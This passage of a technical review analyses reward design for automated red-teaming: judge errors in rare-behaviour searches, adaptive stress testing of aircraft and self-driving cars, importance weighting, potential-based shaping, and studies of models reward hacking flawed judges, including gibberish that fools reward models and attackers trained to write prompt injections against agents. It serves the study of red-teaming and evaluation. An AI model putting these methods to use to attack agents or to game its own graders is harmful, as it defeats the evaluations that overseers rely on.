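A reply's probability doesn't show whether the reply is a failure. The bound measures the chance of getting any reply the judge accepts, so if the judge wrongly accepts some harmless replies, they can make up most of that chance. Suppose that, for some prompt, one reply in a million encourages self-harm, and one in a hundred is harmless but the judge mistakes it for encouragement. The mistaken replies are 10,000 times as likely as the real failure, and an attacker will find it much easier to make them even more likely.

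Transluce ran into this problem in its later search for rare behaviours. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. One of their search methods reads the model's internals and evolves prompts towards a behaviour, and another writes and tests prompts in bulk. They do not say whether the first method uses the propensity bound. An early version of their judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a recommendation of self-harm. They report that automated searches often exploit mistakes like this, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. One would expect this if the real failure is far rarer than the judge's mistake.

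To fix this, they had people label the replies that the search had found. Where the judge disagreed with the labels, a language model revised the judge's instructions, which were a list of yes-or-no questions. They repeated this process until the judge consistently matched the labels. This puts human judgement into the definition of the failure before the final search, much as a programmer does when writing a verifier. But the final search can still exploit a gap in that definition if it finds one that the labelling missed.

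Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many new replies to the prompts in the catalogue and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. Burzyński and colleagues likewise counted successes only in replies from the unmodified target. A loose bound can therefore waste a training run, but it can't add a failure to the final count. A judge model did the counting in both projects, so its errors can still add false failures.

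## Crash search in driving and flight simulators: measured distance to failure

Engineers who test aircraft software and self-driving cars faced sparse reward well before researchers trained language models to write injections. The engineers look for simulated collisions, which a program can confirm from the positions of the vehicles. A good system almost never collides, but the simulator also records how close the vehicles came, so a near miss can receive partial reward without anyone judging it.

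### The reward in adaptive stress testing

The best-known method comes from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The attacker controls the *disturbances*, meaning everything random in the target's surroundings, such as wind or the manoeuvres of other pilots. At each time step it chooses a disturbance *x*, the simulator works out how the target responds, and the attacker receives one of three rewards:

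- *R*_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance, if the run ends without a failure
- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every earlier step, where *p*(*x* | *s*) is how likely the disturbance is in the current state *s* under normal conditions

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so among runs that end in failure, the attacker gets the most reward for the most likely one. This matters because almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment, and engineers mainly want to find plausible failures.

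The likelihood term does not help the attacker find its first failure, because it measures only how ordinary the surroundings are. The log-probabilities in a propensity bound, by contrast, measure how close the target is to a failing output. If a target fails only under unusual disturbances, the likelihood term even steers the attacker towards runs without a failure. Until the attacker finds its first failure, only the miss distance counteracts this.

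### Near collisions between simulated aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The prototypes were compiled programs whose internal state the attacker could not see, so the attacker chose only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds.

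The attacker was a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and runs more simulations on the branches that have given higher rewards. With 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters, it found near collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

Tree search with this reward was clearly better than random sampling. Lee and colleagues say that a suitable distance can greatly speed up the search, but they report no tree search without one, so we can't tell how much the miss distance contributed. They also point out that in the other 82 encounters, it is unclear whether no near collision was possible or the search missed it.

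Many of the failures were very unlikely in practice. In some, a pilot manoeuvred against ACAS X's advice for several seconds before following it. In a more useful failure, three aircraft all received conflicting messages, and ACAS X instructed them to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

### When a small miss is a poor guide

The miss distance is a measurement because a program computes it from the simulated positions. Anyone who repeats the run gets the same number, and an attacker cannot improve it by making a hopeless run look promising. But a person decides which distance to measure, and a bad choice can rank the wrong run higher.

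Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The failure zone, however, is five times as wide as it is high. These two made-up misses show the problem:

| Miss | Horizontal gap | Vertical gap | Straight-line distance | Change needed for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 feet | 110 feet | 463 feet | 10 feet vertically |
| B | 0 feet | 300 feet | 300 feet | 200 feet vertically |

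Miss B gets the higher reward, although miss A is much closer to counting as a failure. A designer could correct this by measuring the distance to the edge of the failure zone.

When the distance is measured also matters. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. A run without a collision received a reward of −10,000 minus 1,000 times the distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the run.

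If the car brakes safely and is standing two metres from the pedestrian when the run ends, the reward is −12,000. In another run, the car misses the pedestrian by half a metre at full speed and drives on for two seconds, ending about 22 metres away with a reward of about −32,000. The formula therefore gives the safe stop a higher reward than the near miss. Measuring the closest approach, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

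Even a well-chosen distance cannot guarantee that a near miss lies on the way to a crash. A pedestrian might repeatedly pass just behind the car, where no small change in walking speed would cause a collision. The car's real weakness might be a pattern of sensor noise that makes it fail to detect a pedestrian, even though with slightly less noise it might brake early and stop far away. An attacker that follows the distance will keep refining the runs where the pedestrian passes close behind the car. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, acknowledge that the method is "susceptible to local convergence", meaning that it can settle on a result that is better than similar ones but far from the best. None of these papers measures how often the search gets stuck on near misses that don't lead to a crash.

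Even so, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the crosswalk attacker found collisions in all three scenarios, within about a million simulator steps each. In two of them, the pedestrian was to blame, so those collisions gave the car's designers nothing to fix. The verifier correctly confirmed the collisions, but it counted every one as a failure of the car.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used a published set of driving rules, written as formulas about speed and distance. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for a large enough share of the run, and they based partial credit on that share instead of the distance to the pedestrian. The car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision found with the old reward, but in most collisions found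 with the new one, it had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

The new partial credit is also measured, but it depends on the assumption that more improper driving makes a collision more likely. It may also be sparser, because under these rules driving counts as improper only once the situation is already dangerous. Runs that never become dangerous all get the same score, however close they came to danger.

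### Searching without a distance

Some failures have no obvious distance. For these cases, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, adapted an algorithm that had set records on video games with very rare rewards. Their version works as follows:

1. It stores the sequences of disturbances that it has tried, and groups together those that reach the same time step with a similar latest disturbance.
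2. It picks a stored sequence, favouring those it has seldom used and those with a high estimated reward.
3. It replays that sequence exactly and tries random disturbances from there.
4. It stores any new or better sequences and repeats the process.

They compared this with tree search and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, giving each method 100 iterations at the crosswalk:

| Scenario | Miss distance in the reward? | Neural network | Tree search | Go-Explore |
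|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 50 steps | Yes | Found a crash | Found a crash | Found a crash |
| Medium, 50 steps | No | None | Found a crash | Found a crash |
| Hard, 100 steps | No | None | None | Found a crash |

When it had the distance, the neural network found the most likely crash of the three methods before any further refinement, but it failed in both scenarios without the distance. The experiment does not show that removing the distance caused these failures, because the easy scenario, which included the distance, also started the pedestrian two metres closer to the car's lane, so that average behaviour led to a crash. The comparison between the medium and hard scenarios is cleaner because only the number and length of the steps changed.

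Go-Explore gets no information about how close a run came to a crash. Like PISmith's entropy bonus, it makes the search more varied. It also saves the attacker from rediscovering a long sequence from the beginning. It would still find nothing if no sequence it could reach caused a crash.

Koren and Kochenderfer then used each crash as a demonstration. They trained a neural network to cause a crash from the last step of the run, then from the second-to-last, and so on back to the start. This made the crashes more likely for every method that had found one. The network always began near a known failure, so its reward was no longer sparse. However, this stage can't start until another search has found the first crash.

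### Predicting failures from weaker agents

A tester can also use partial information to choose the next test without counting that information in the final score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this with two simulated agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

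Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network, the *failure predictor*, to estimate the chance of failure from given starting conditions. The finished humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 runs, far too rarely to provide training examples. Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often during training, so the predictor learned from existing records of those failures, with the agent's stage of training as one of its inputs.

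The tester sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of runs needed across five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Retrying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure. For one humanoid agent, none of those conditions caused a failure, because the agent had learned to handle them but was still vulnerable to others.

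The predictor is a learned proxy, but its score never counts as a failure. If it wrongly rates a harmless track as dangerous, the tester wastes a run. How useful the predictor is depends on whether weaker agents fail in ways similar to the finished agent. Training an attacker on weaker language models relies on a similar assumption. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in entirely different ways.

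### How weighting corrects the failure rate

Testing the most dangerous conditions produces many failures, so the raw failure rate is far higher than the rate under normal conditions. *Importance weighting* corrects this by counting each failure as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is how often condition *x* occurs normally and *q*(*x*) is how often the tester chooses it.

A made-up example with two kinds of track shows how this works:

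| Track | Normal share | Chance of failure | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1.98 |
| Difficult | 1% | 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.02 |

The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.11%. In 1,000 tests, the tester can expect 50 failures on difficult tracks and 0.05 on ordinary ones, a raw rate of about 5%. The weighted estimate is (50 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98)/1,000, which is again about 0.11%. Random testing would produce only about one failure in 1,000 tests, so its estimate would be much less precise.

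The general argument uses the same step as the propensity bound. If *f*(*x*) is the true chance of failure, the average weighted result is

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

The tester's choice *q* cancels, leaving the failure rate under normal conditions. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repeated tests, even if the predictor that determined *q* is poor. This holds only if the tester has some chance of trying every condition that can cause a failure. If the predictor gives a dangerous condition a risk of exactly zero, the tester never runs it and the estimate will be too low.

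Uesato and colleagues accepted each sampled condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They prove that this rule gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are exact. Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single evaluation. Suppose the tester in the example ran only one test in 1,000 on ordinary tracks. A failure there would have a weight of 990 and raise the estimated failure rate by 99 percentage points. This would happen in about one evaluation in 10,000, and all the others would miss the risk of failure on ordinary tracks. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the estimate from the random tests if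 those find several failures, which at most doubles the number of tests.

### Removing uneventful moments from training

A crash can also be hard to learn from because it follows hundreds of moments that had nothing to do with it. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by removing those moments. Every tenth of a second, their attacker chose an action for each of the eight vehicles nearest a self-driving car. In one experiment, it earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

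Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces every action in a run that ends in a crash, including a slight acceleration long before the danger arose. If an action has no effect on whether a crash follows, its contributions to the update average to zero over many runs, but they do not cancel exactly in a limited sample. When crashes are rare, this noise can hide the contributions of the few actions that mattered.

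Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the *critical* moments, which they identified with a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. The filter removed 99.3% of the time steps, including every step from 80.5% of the runs. Trained on the remaining data, the attacker learned to cause more crashes. When it was trained on all the data with the same algorithm and reward, it made no progress from the beginning.

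The filter uses a measure of danger to choose which moments to train on, but the attacker gets no reward for danger itself. Wrongly keeping a moment makes training slightly noisier, while removing one that mattered, such as a lane change that sets up a crash several seconds later, deprives the attacker of that part of the signal. The method also needs some runs to end in a crash.

In their main experiment, they trained the surrounding vehicles to make the estimate of the car's crash rate more precise. On a simulated two-lane highway, crashes became about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic, and importance weighting corrected the estimate for this. Reaching the chosen precision took about 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. The agreement between the two methods could not be checked to much better than 30%, because the published crash rate and number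 of runs for normal traffic imply only about 37 crashes in 234 million runs.

When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the attacker's current behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed way of driving. They also tested a real self-driving car on two physical tracks in simulated traffic.

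### What recent work has changed

The newer papers mostly revise the assumption that a weaker or less compute-intensive stand-in fails like the real target. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) first trains failure predictors on a stand-in agent, then keeps correcting them with results from the target. When those results are scarce, it adjusts how it combines the predictors instead of retraining them.

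*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) says more explicitly that failures found in simulators or related systems often do not transfer to the target. Its method uses a limited number of tests on the target to learn how far off the stand-in's results are. In driving, object manipulation and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. Uesato and colleagues reported a much larger improvement, but the two results are not directly comparable because the tasks, testing budgets and measures of success differ.

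Adaptive stress testing still appears in safety research, including work on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Tied scores also remain a problem. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent earns the same reward in every successful test, so a tester cannot tell from the reward which success came closest to failure. The paper's method instead starts with the conditions that people expect to be hardest.

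For the same task, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer had already proposed an alternative that measures how far the final state of the cart and pole is from the limits that define a failure.

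## Whether partial credit brings unverified judgement back

A simulator can measure how close two cars came to colliding, but for most language model failures the only available estimate of closeness is a judge's opinion. AutoInject and Slingshot add that opinion to the reward, even though designers reward confirmed failures to keep opinion out. The judge's score can't turn a failed attack into a confirmed one, but it can change which attacks the attacker learns to write, and therefore how reassuring it is when the attacker finds nothing.

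### Two opposite answers

The argument that partial credit brings unverified judgement back starts with groups in which every attempt fails. The verifier gives these attempts the same reward, so only the judge's scores distinguish them. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which gives the judge's scores full effect whatever weight the designer chose. Against a strong target, every attempt fails in nearly all early groups, so the judge may have determined the attacker's style and strategy by the time the verifier confirms a first failure in the target. Good scoring will have moved the attacker towards a real weakness, but bad scoring will have moved it away, and only a successful attempt could correct that.

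The argument that judgement does no harm is that it guides the search for failures but plays no part in proving them. Software testers often follow hunches, and a bug found on a hunch is still a real bug. If the log shows that the agent sent the private file, the failure is real however the judge scored the injection. Search is also biased without a judge. An attacker that never succeeds keeps the tendencies of its starting model, and people steer it when they write its prompt or choose its intermediate targets. Even a mediocre judge might help the attacker find a few failures it would otherwise have missed, and a program would have confirmed each one.

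Both arguments are sound, because they concern different effects of the judge.

### Three things that judgement can affect

Judgement can affect whether a reported failure is real, which failures the attacker looks for, and what it proves when the attacker finds nothing.

Partial credit does not affect whether a reported failure is real, as long as a verifier confirms every failure and the judge has no part in the check. AutoInject and Slingshot meet this condition. The red team also has to report the verifier's results rather than the training reward, because Slingshot's formula can give a failed attempt a higher reward than a successful one.

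The judge directly influences which failures the attacker looks for. Suppose a target is vulnerable to both plainly worded and elaborate injections, and the judge rates plain attempts at 0.3 and elaborate ones at 0.8. The attacker will probably learn to write elaborate ones. Every failure it reports is real, but the developer fixes only that weakness and deploys the model with the other.

The effect on an empty result needs a little probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that some weakness exists, and the attacker would find it with probability *d* if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists is

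P(weakness | nothing found) = 0.5(1 − *d*) / [0.5(1 − *d*) + 0.5] = (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.9, an empty result lowers the chance of a weakness from 50% to 9%. If *d* is 0.3, the chance falls only to 41%. Partial credit can raise *d* for the kinds of attack that the judge scores highly and lower it for the rest. If *d* is 0.9 for elaborate attacks and 0.1 for plain ones, an empty result leaves a 9% chance of a weakness to elaborate attacks and a 47% chance of a weakness to plain ones.

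A red team could estimate *d* by planting known weaknesses in copies of the target and counting how many the attacker finds, though planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Without partial credit, *d* may be close to zero anyway, as it was for Yin and colleagues' small attacker before it trained against weaker targets.

### Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Long before language-model judges existed, reinforcement learning researchers asked whether a designer can guide a learner without changing what it ends up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, riding in circles scores higher than reaching the goal, because the bicycle can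 collect those points again on every lap. This happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalizing it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds to every step from *s* to *s*′ the reward

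*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is unrelated to AutoInject's preference weight. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. Without discounting, moving to a state with a higher potential earns points and moving back loses the same number, so returning to the starting state adds nothing to the total. Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped and original rewards have the same best policies (rules for choosing actions) for any choice of Φ. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

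The proof of the first result is short. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. It equals the immediate reward *R* plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(*s*′) on the right, gives

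*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with *Q* − Φ in place of *Q*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

The theorem seems to offer what a red team needs, because even a terrible judge could not change which attacks are best if its rating served as Φ.

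### Why the theorem gives this attacker nothing

Suppose the attacker writes an injection token by token. The state is the training case together with the text so far, and Φ is the judge's rating of that text. Training of this kind usually has no discounting, so γ is 1, and the added rewards over *N* steps are

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*_{N−1})] = Φ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀)

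When the shaping rewards over an attempt are added up with discounting, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must also be zero wherever an attempt stops, or shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In its example, one ending earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Their shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending that earns nothing scores higher whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99.

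When Φ(*s*_N) is zero, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every attempt that starts from the same prompt. Suppose the judge rates the empty text at 0.2, one injection at 0.9 just before it ends, and another at 0.1 at the same point. The last step subtracts 0.9 from the first injection's sum and 0.1 from the second's, so both total −0.2.

A constant like this disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so if all the attempts fail, the shaped attacker learns nothing, just like the unshaped one. If the designer kept the judge's final rating instead of setting it to zero, their rewards would differ. But the rating would then be an ordinary bonus for the finished text, like AutoInject's or Slingshot's, and the theorem does not cover it.

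Potential-based shaping helps some learners that store action values. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same updates as initializing the learner's action values from the potential. The judge's opinion is then a first guess that experience gradually replaces. GRPO stores no action values, so it cannot use the judge's opinion this way.

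A reward can also resemble the theorem's formula without having its guarantee. In Wang's household-chore experiments, the extra reward at each step was a small weight times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. With the weight at 0.1, these rewards could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But the potential measured the accuracy of the agent's own predictions instead of the state of the environment, so the theorem did not apply. His implementation of GRPO also normalized single steps, up to 200 at a time, which turned tiny changes in accuracy into advantages of 7 to 9. All eleven runs that kept this reward under the usual normalization collapsed.

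### A small bonus is not safe either

A designer might instead pay 1 for a confirmed failure and add at most 0.2 for the judge's rating, so that every success earns more than every unsuccessful attempt. But training maximizes the *average* reward of a kind of attack, and most attempts with a good attack may still fail:

| Attack | How often it works | Judge's rating | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
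| A | never | 1.0 | 0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 |
| B | 10% of the time | 0.3 | 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16 |

Maximizing this reward favours attack A, which never works. With a bonus of weight *w*, an attack with success rate *s* and rating *j* earns less than an attack that never works but has a perfect rating whenever *s* is below *w*(1 − *j*). For B's rating, that threshold is 14%. For an attack with the same rating that works once in 1,000 attempts to earn more, *w* would have to be below about 0.0014.

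Under GRPO, even that might not be enough. Suppose a group of eight contains four attempts with each attack. The chance that B fails all four times is 0.9⁴, or 66%. When that happens, each attempt with A gets an advantage of +1 and each attempt with B gets −1. B does better in the other 34% of groups, but averaged over all outcomes, its four attempts have a total advantage of about −2.3. Reducing the weight to 0.02 gives B more than five times A's average reward (0.106 against 0.02), but B's total advantage rises only to about −2.1 and stays near there as the weight shrinks further. Training would push the attacker away from B, the attack that works, until the designer removed either the bonus or the division by the standard deviation.

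The example assumes a judge that is badly wrong about these two attacks. If the judge usually gave higher ratings to attacks that were more likely to work, the same bonus would speed up the search. Whether the judge ranks attacks correctly matters more than the size of the bonus, but a designer can't check the ranking while every attempt fails.

### Phasing the bonus out

Once the bonus is removed, A earns 0 and B earns 0.10 on average, so the attacker should switch to B. But it can learn to do so only if it still writes B often enough to be rewarded for it. If training on the judge's ratings has already reduced the probability of writing B to one in a billion, removing the bonus won't bring B back.

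Wang's experiments suggest that the result is sensitive to when the extra reward is removed. Lowering its weight gradually did not prevent collapse, and performance began to fall when the weight had dropped only from 0.1 to about 0.07. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the extra reward early, while the agents were still improving. Nothing he tried restored an agent after it had collapsed. The right time to remove a judge's bonus in a cold start may be different, because his reward came from a program and his agents could already complete some tasks. Still, lowering the weight gradually is unlikely to help in groups where the weight cancels out. AutoInject's schedule also never reaches zero.

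A designer could use the verifier's results to decide when to remove the judge's bonus. For example, the bonus could apply to a training case only until three attempts at it have succeeded, after which it could no longer outweigh a known success on that case. But the bonus would remain on cases where no attempt succeeds, and training on those could undo what the attacker learned from other cases, because all the cases share one set of weights. A time limit on the bonus across all cases would at least end this interference.

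### Letting the judge choose what to try

The judge can also help without adding to the reward. Suppose the attacker writes 64 drafts, the judge picks eight, the target runs only those, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The judge's approval then earns the attacker nothing by itself. Attack A earns 0 however often the judge picks it, and attack B earns 1 whenever the target runs it and it works. GPT-Red's attacker uses judges' comments in a similar way.

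This helps to the extent that the judge picks better than chance. If one in 10,000 drafts works, but one in 2,000 of the judge's picks does, the attacker needs about 2,000 runs of the target for each informative group instead of 10,000. Writing and rating the extra drafts usually takes much less compute than running an agent through a task. The judge does not help in a true cold start, when none of its picks works.

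The judge would still influence which failures the attacker finds. If the judge always ranks one kind of attack last, it never reaches the target, and the attacker can't discover that it works. Picking two of the eight drafts at random would give every draft some chance of being tried. It would also let the red team estimate the success rate of unfiltered drafts, using the same importance weighting that Uesato and colleagues used for simulated drivers.

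### How a model finds a flaw in its judge

The hopeless attack with a perfect rating is a made-up example. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how often something like it arises in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, and one of seven judge models decided the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim that the answer is right. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two to get the kind's *exposure*, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step. If a step has 256 answers, and 4% of them are of a kind the judge accepts 60% of the time, that kind's exposure is about 6.

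The model started to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that kind in only six. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent exploitation. The judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

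Exploitation depended on how difficult the problems were. All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time. No run was exploited on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward may be the only reward in its group. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an undeserved reward received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as it would have on an easy one.

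These results depend on worthless answers that the experimenters deliberately put into the fine-tuning data, replacing about a quarter of the examples. They did this because the untrained model almost never wrote such answers (19 in 174,760). Three control runs without the added answers showed no exploitation. In six further runs where they made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, exposure again predicted the first exploit every time. It is still unknown whether a larger model would find these flaws by itself.

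### A known bias added to an honest score

Lyu and colleagues' judge supplied the whole reward, whereas partial credit adds a judge's score to a more trustworthy one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to partial credit. One judge scored a four-billion-parameter model's answers against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a particular format, or self-praise. The experimenters recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the model began to optimise for the bonus.

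This happened in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset:

| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following data | Health data |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings | no hacking seen | step 68 |
| Certain words | step 116 | step 91 |
| A particular format | step 301 | no hacking seen |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

The model found a feature sooner if it tended to occur in good answers at the start of training. The honest score rewarded those answers, so the feature spread with them before the bonus had much effect. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took longest to find and did the most damage. Training without the bonus raised a health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, even though the reward still included the honest score.

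Wang and colleagues also tried weights of 0.3 and 1.0 in representative runs. The hacking started earlier with a larger bonus, but once it started, it spread at about the same speed with all three weights.

### Gibberish with top marks

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for the worst-case failure of a reward model, a network trained to score answers as people would. The one they tested ranked first on a public benchmark. They converted a language model's output into meaningless strings and trained the language model with GRPO to raise the score those strings received. With one conversion, 97.6% of the strings outscored GPT-5's reference answer to the same question, and with another all 800 did. The strings averaged 33.6 and 43.8 respectively, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never beat the reference,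 so training had found particular kinds of gibberish that the reward model overrates.

Models trained in the usual way can also drift towards such strings, though an ordinary attacker might never reach them, because it writes language and nobody scrambles its output. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge that could see the correct answers to school mathematics problems scored a model's solutions from 1 to 5. The model learned to fill its output with brackets and web-page tags. The judge's score rose steeply, while accuracy peaked early. A penalty for moving away from the starting model and a penalty on large gradients each limited the damage. AutoInject uses the first penalty, but PISmith removed it to help its attacker explore. Adding a judge to PISmith's algorithm would therefore make it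 riskier.

### A judge that did no harm

Some evidence points the other way. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate which features had determined the decision in each of 124,416 possible situations, so they could score every explanation exactly. They trained the model on several flawed scores and tracked the exact score during training.

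One flawed score used a simple formula to check whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature always passes this check, and the model learned to do that. The flawed score reached 0.94 while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the exact score to 0.87. Training on a language model's verdict worked about as well, so in this case the verdict was a safer training signal than the formula.

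The judge's task was easier than rating failed attacks, because it only replaced the step that identifies which features an explanation mentions. But Arunkumar and colleagues offer a general reason for the result, which is that a flawed score does little harm if it still ranks answers in the right order. Before training, they measure a score's selection error, which is how often it ranks the worse of two answers higher. The selection error was 21% for the exploited formula and 50% for a score based only on whether the decision was right.

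A red team could measure its judge's selection error against a weaker target. It would run a few hundred injections many times each to find their success rates, show the judge pairs of them, and count how often the judge prefers the less successful one. An error rate of 50% would mean the judge does no better than chance. A high error rate would be a reason to leave the judge out, though a low one would not guarantee that it ranks attacks correctly for a stronger target.

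### What changes when a program confirms the successes

None of these experiments trained an attacker against a separate target with a verifier. With a verifier, gibberish that a judge scores highly usually earns only the bonus, because it rarely makes an agent call a forbidden tool. The verifier also lets designers see when hacking begins, because the judge's score rises while the rate of confirmed failures falls.

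During a cold start, both advantages disappear. The confirmed rate is zero whether the attacker is getting closer to a success or drifting into nonsense, and the bonus is the only reward available. Lyu and colleagues' way of counting shows how much more often the attacker can be rewarded for empty drafts than for successes. Suppose 4% of an attacker's drafts are empty but impressive, and the judge gives 60% of these a high rating. In 256 attempts, that makes about six high ratings. If another 1% of its drafts each have a 1 in 100 chance of working, those attempts produce 0.026 successes on average, so the high ratings are about 240 times as frequent. Even if a success were worth five times as much as a high rating, the empty drafts would still earn about 48 times as much reward in total.

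AutoInject and Slingshot show little sign of such a collapse. AutoInject's runs are short, and Slingshot's attacker already succeeded on its training tasks. The experiments with flawed judges therefore apply most directly to a long run against a target that the attacker never beats, which neither method tested.

### Approval and correctness

Checking the judge against people worked for PISmith's yes-or-no decisions. But people can't see how close a failed attack came, so their agreement with a judge's partial-credit score wouldn't show that the score is correct.

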